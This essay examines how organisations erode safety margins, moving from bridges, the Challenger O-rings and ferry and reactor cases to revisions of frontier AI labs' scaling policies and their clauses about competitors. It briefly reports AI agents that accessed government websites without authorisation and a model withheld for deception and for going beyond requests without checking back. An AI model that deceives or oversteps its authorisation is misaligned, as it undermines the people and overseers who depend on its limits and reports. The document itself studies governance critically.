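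Suspension bridges lost a safety margin in this way. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, which opened in 1903, has trusses 40 feet deep to stiffen a main span of 1,600 feet, a ratio of 1 to 40. Later designers found that shallower decks carried traffic well. By 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had girders only 8 feet deep for a span of 2,800 feet, or 1 to 350. It collapsed four months after opening, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, because the deck began to twist in a way that its designers had not checked. The deep trusses of older bridges had prevented this twisting, although no one had relied on them to do so. The slimmer bridges that stayed up were good evidence that shallow decks could carry traffic, but very poor evidence that they could withstand wind.

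A company might similarly loosen a filter on chemistry questions after a year without an incident. But if a capable attacker tries the system once every two years on average, about 61% of years will have no attempt, whether or not the filter works.

### Damage counted as margin

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The rings had eroded on earlier flights, once to a depth of a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three.

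Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to this claim in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report. He compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. A beam with a safety factor of three would carry three times that load without cracking, so the cracked beam has no safety factor. The designers had not meant the rings to erode, so the original limit state was any erosion. Officials had in effect replaced it with complete failure.

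The factor of three also did not account for errors in predicting the erosion. NASA's formula came from a curve fitted to scattered data, and some data points were twice as high as the curve predicted. Erosion predicted to reach a third of the radius could therefore reach two thirds. Feynman noted similar uncertainty in the formula's other constants, and a second doubling would give four thirds, more than enough to make the ring fail.

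Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The 24 flights without a loss before Challenger could not settle which estimate was right, because such a record would be 79% likely at the first rate and nearly certain at the second. The Challenger launch was also 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any before it, so the record applied only in part. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way people come to accept a departure from the design because nothing terrible has followed it so far.

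Organisations may also be tempted to overlook cases where AI agents go beyond their instructions without causing damage. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed several such cases in September, including agents that accessed government websites without authorisation. If agents are required to stay within their instructions, these cases are failures even if they did no harm. OpenAI treated them as failures and paused the training of its most advanced models.

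### Cost and workload

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model of such drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, work takes place within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third there are accidents. Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move work towards the third. People notice a budget overrun or an exhausted team, but they often can't see the boundary of safe operation until somebody crosses it. Several layers of protection can make this worse, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold.

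One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. An officer was supposed to check that they were shut but had to be on the bridge at about the same time, so officers had come to assume that the crew member would close them. The captain assumed that the doors were closed unless told otherwise. A manager had urged crews to leave Zeebrugge early, and the company had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. The instruction to check the doors remained in force. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983 without harm.

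Safety testers at AI companies also work under time pressure. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (2026) lists where the company fell short of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most minimal risk to safety.

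Anthropic's October 2024 version doubled the interval between tests and dropped the buffer. Anthropic said that staff had been forced to put frequency ahead of thoroughness to test every quarter, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but at METR's measured pace the growth factor for a six-month-old result is nearly twice that for a three-month-old one, so the more thorough tests would have to remove a lot of error to make up for being older.

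### More output from the same plant

A nuclear plant's owner can often increase a reactor's output beyond its original rating, a change called *uprating*. The owner must show that temperatures and pressures in an accident would stay within the regulator's limits. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency set up a task group on safety margins because plants were making several changes at once, such as raising power, extending their operating lives and using fuel for longer. A plant might meet every limit after each change and still end up much closer to several of them.

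American rules require the metal around a reactor's fuel to stay below 1,204°C. Suppose engineers predict a peak of 900°C in a certain accident, with a standard deviation of 80°C. After a power increase, they predict 1,000°C with the same standard deviation. Both predictions are within the limit, but if the errors are normally distributed, the chance of exceeding it in that accident has risen from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 190. The task group's final report (2007) therefore proposed calculating how often loads would exceed capacities across all accident sequences, before and after the whole set of changes. The agency later applied the method to a hypothetical 10% power increase at Zion, a closed plant in Illinois.

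Such a calculation covers only the failures that analysts include. In 2002 the owner of Quad Cities Unit 2, also in Illinois, raised the reactor's output by about 18%. Within months the steam dryer, which removes water droplets, had cracked because the faster steam flow made it vibrate.

A developer uprates a model by giving it better tools, more computing time or permission to act without approval. Five changes that each add 20% to what the model can do multiply its ability by about 2.5, yet no version looks much more dangerous than the one before. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) partly guards against this. It requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model it has publicly analysed. Small gains since the last analysis are therefore counted together. But the rule concerns new models,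 so new tools for an old model might not trigger it.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 version publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

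Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits this commitment into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and the company writes that it cannot commit to following this second list unilaterally.

For some dangers the two lists are nearly the same. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The lists differ most for models that could automate AI research, where the industry standard calls for a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan lists activities such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of the model's behaviour.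 The industry standard concerns the risk itself, but a company can complete every activity on a list like Anthropic's while the risk keeps rising.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the field. The company added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

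Suppose five developers each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and society would accept a total of 1%. If one developer stops, the total is still 4%. If its customers then move to a careless rival and double that rival's risk, the total returns to 5%, so stopping alone may achieve nothing. But all five developers can truthfully make this argument for continuing, and if they all act on it, the total stays at 5%.

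The complaint Mowshowitz relayed about the loss of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop is strongest on timing. A promise to stop regardless of competitors requires little sacrifice until a model approaches the threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. The company replaced the policy two weeks later. The change is also in tension with the view of its chief executive, Amodei (2026), who argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company's responsible practices lead rivals to follow, because recruits and customers reward them. If that effect is strong, a unilateral promise that required real sacrifice would also reduce the risk from rivals.

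In Anthropic's defence, earlier versions of its policy had warned that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing if it thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution to that risk. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report.

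Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, and not every revision loosened it. In April the trustees gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May the threshold for novel weapons changed from a model that could significantly help a capable team to one that could replace a world-leading specialist, which sounds harder to reach. In July Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress at its usual rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without them. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady rate may simply continue. This reason concerns what the threshold should mean and does not depend on new evidence about danger.

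### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving models that can automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay, but the promise holds only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, so a delay is then left to the company's judgement. Amodei considers a close race normal, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

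Other developers have comparable clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak by itself. If OpenAI's safeguards let through 2% of dangerous requests and the rival's let through 20%, OpenAI could let its own rate rise to 19% and still meet the condition. The protection therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. Under it, the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

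Competitors can also affect a company's margin when its thresholds depend on what other models already offer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model may fall below these thresholds because a rival's model already offers the same help. OpenAI instead measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

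Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. If each release gives an attacker 10% more help than the best model already on the market, it looks nearly harmless compared with its rivals, but after seven releases the help has almost doubled from the original baseline.

### A release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". She described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

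The model performed better at its tasks but behaved worse, and the company did not let the better performance offset the worse behaviour. It gave up a finished product shortly before launch, when the pressure to reinterpret a limit is greatest. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

It is harder to judge how firm the limit was. OpenAI gave no figure for the bar or for how far the model fell short of it. The decision came a week after the pause in training and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced public pressure over safety. The limit might not hold under less scrutiny.

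Anthropic also held back work on its models, though no specific incident prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, who were once its closest allies.

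The delay weakens the claim that one company can't afford to slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although many things can move a share price in a single day. But the February policy did not require the delay, so this margin depends on what the company's current leaders decide. Amodei's proposed legislation would block any company's models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is close to a rule Anthropic no longer applies to itself.

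### Telling erosion from revision

Reducing a margin is a justified revision when new evidence shows that the margin was larger than its target required, and erosion when there is no such evidence. The 2017 recalculation of the American bridge factors was a revision, because it used far more traffic data and kept β near 3.5. People inside an organisation may sincerely believe they are revising a margin when they are eroding it, so outsiders need signs that don't depend on anyone's motives.

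When an organisation reduces a safety margin, three things are fairly easy to observe. The first is whether it stated, before it had anything to gain, what would justify a smaller margin. The second is who approved the change, and whether keeping the old margin would have left them worse off. The third is whether the evidence for the change came from outside the organisation.

The table applies these tests to four changes. In one, from May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stronger security standard must resist. It said the threat it had in mind came from large numbers of users, not from a few employees able to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

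| Change | Reason stated beforehand | Who approved it | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA accepts eroded O-rings | No, the design allowed no erosion | Officials responsible for flights | No, its own tests and flights |
| Anthropic lengthens its test interval, 2024 | No, the change followed a missed deadline | Its board | No, its own experience |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 2025 | No, the reason came with the change | Its board | No, its own threat analysis |
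| Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment, 2026 | Partly, in a warning about rivals | Its board, after consulting the trustees | No, the situation had not yet arisen |

None of the four passes all three tests, but they aren't equally bad. The O-ring decision contradicted physical evidence of failure, while Anthropic's longer interval may have produced better tests, and its argument about competitors may be correct. When a change fails a test, outsiders should ask for more evidence before they accept it as a revision. A company can also pass the first test too easily, by stating in advance a reason broad enough to fit almost any situation.

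It is also useful to look at the direction of many changes together. If margins were equally likely to prove too large or too small, eight honest revisions in a row would all loosen the rules only about 0.4% of the time. Real margins may not be so evenly balanced, but a company that never finds evidence for more caution should explain why.

### Making erosion visible

Publishing the margin is the most direct remedy, because outsiders can then see when it changes. The EU Code already requires companies to report their margins to the AI Office, though not to the public. But a margin that nobody can measure won't last, as Anthropic's sixfold buffer showed. A company could publish its measurement method along with the margin and, after changing methods, run the old one alongside the new one for a while. Otherwise it could switch to a more lenient test and still report a sixfold margin when the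 real margin had shrunk.

Outside review addresses where the evidence comes from. Anthropic requires reviewers to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. A review is compulsory only if the trustees request one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report has significant redactions. The company judges whether those last two conditions hold. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still make the final decision, and the yearly outside audit checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like that of employees. They could notice the informal shortcuts in Rasmussen's model, which never reach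 a written report.

Change logs take little effort to keep, and most of the history here comes from Anthropic's. The company publishes marked-up comparisons for many of its small revisions, but its version list has none for the February 2026 rewrite, the largest change of all. The entry for that rewrite in the policy's own log is two sentences long, with a link to an explanation. A log would be more useful if it recorded whether each change raises or lowers the margin, and the evidence for that. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* comes closer to this for the company's safety goals, because it keeps the original wording and target date of each former goal beside the outcome, which Anthropic grades itself.

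California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their safety frameworks. An explanation published afterwards can't stop a change made to get a product out. The owner of an American nuclear plant must get the regulator's approval before raising a reactor's power, whereas Anthropic's policy allows a revision to take effect on the day it is published. A two-month notice period would do little harm when a revision is justified. It would have kept the narrower security standard of May 2025 from taking effect before the release of Claude Opus 4, unless Anthropic had proposed the change in March.
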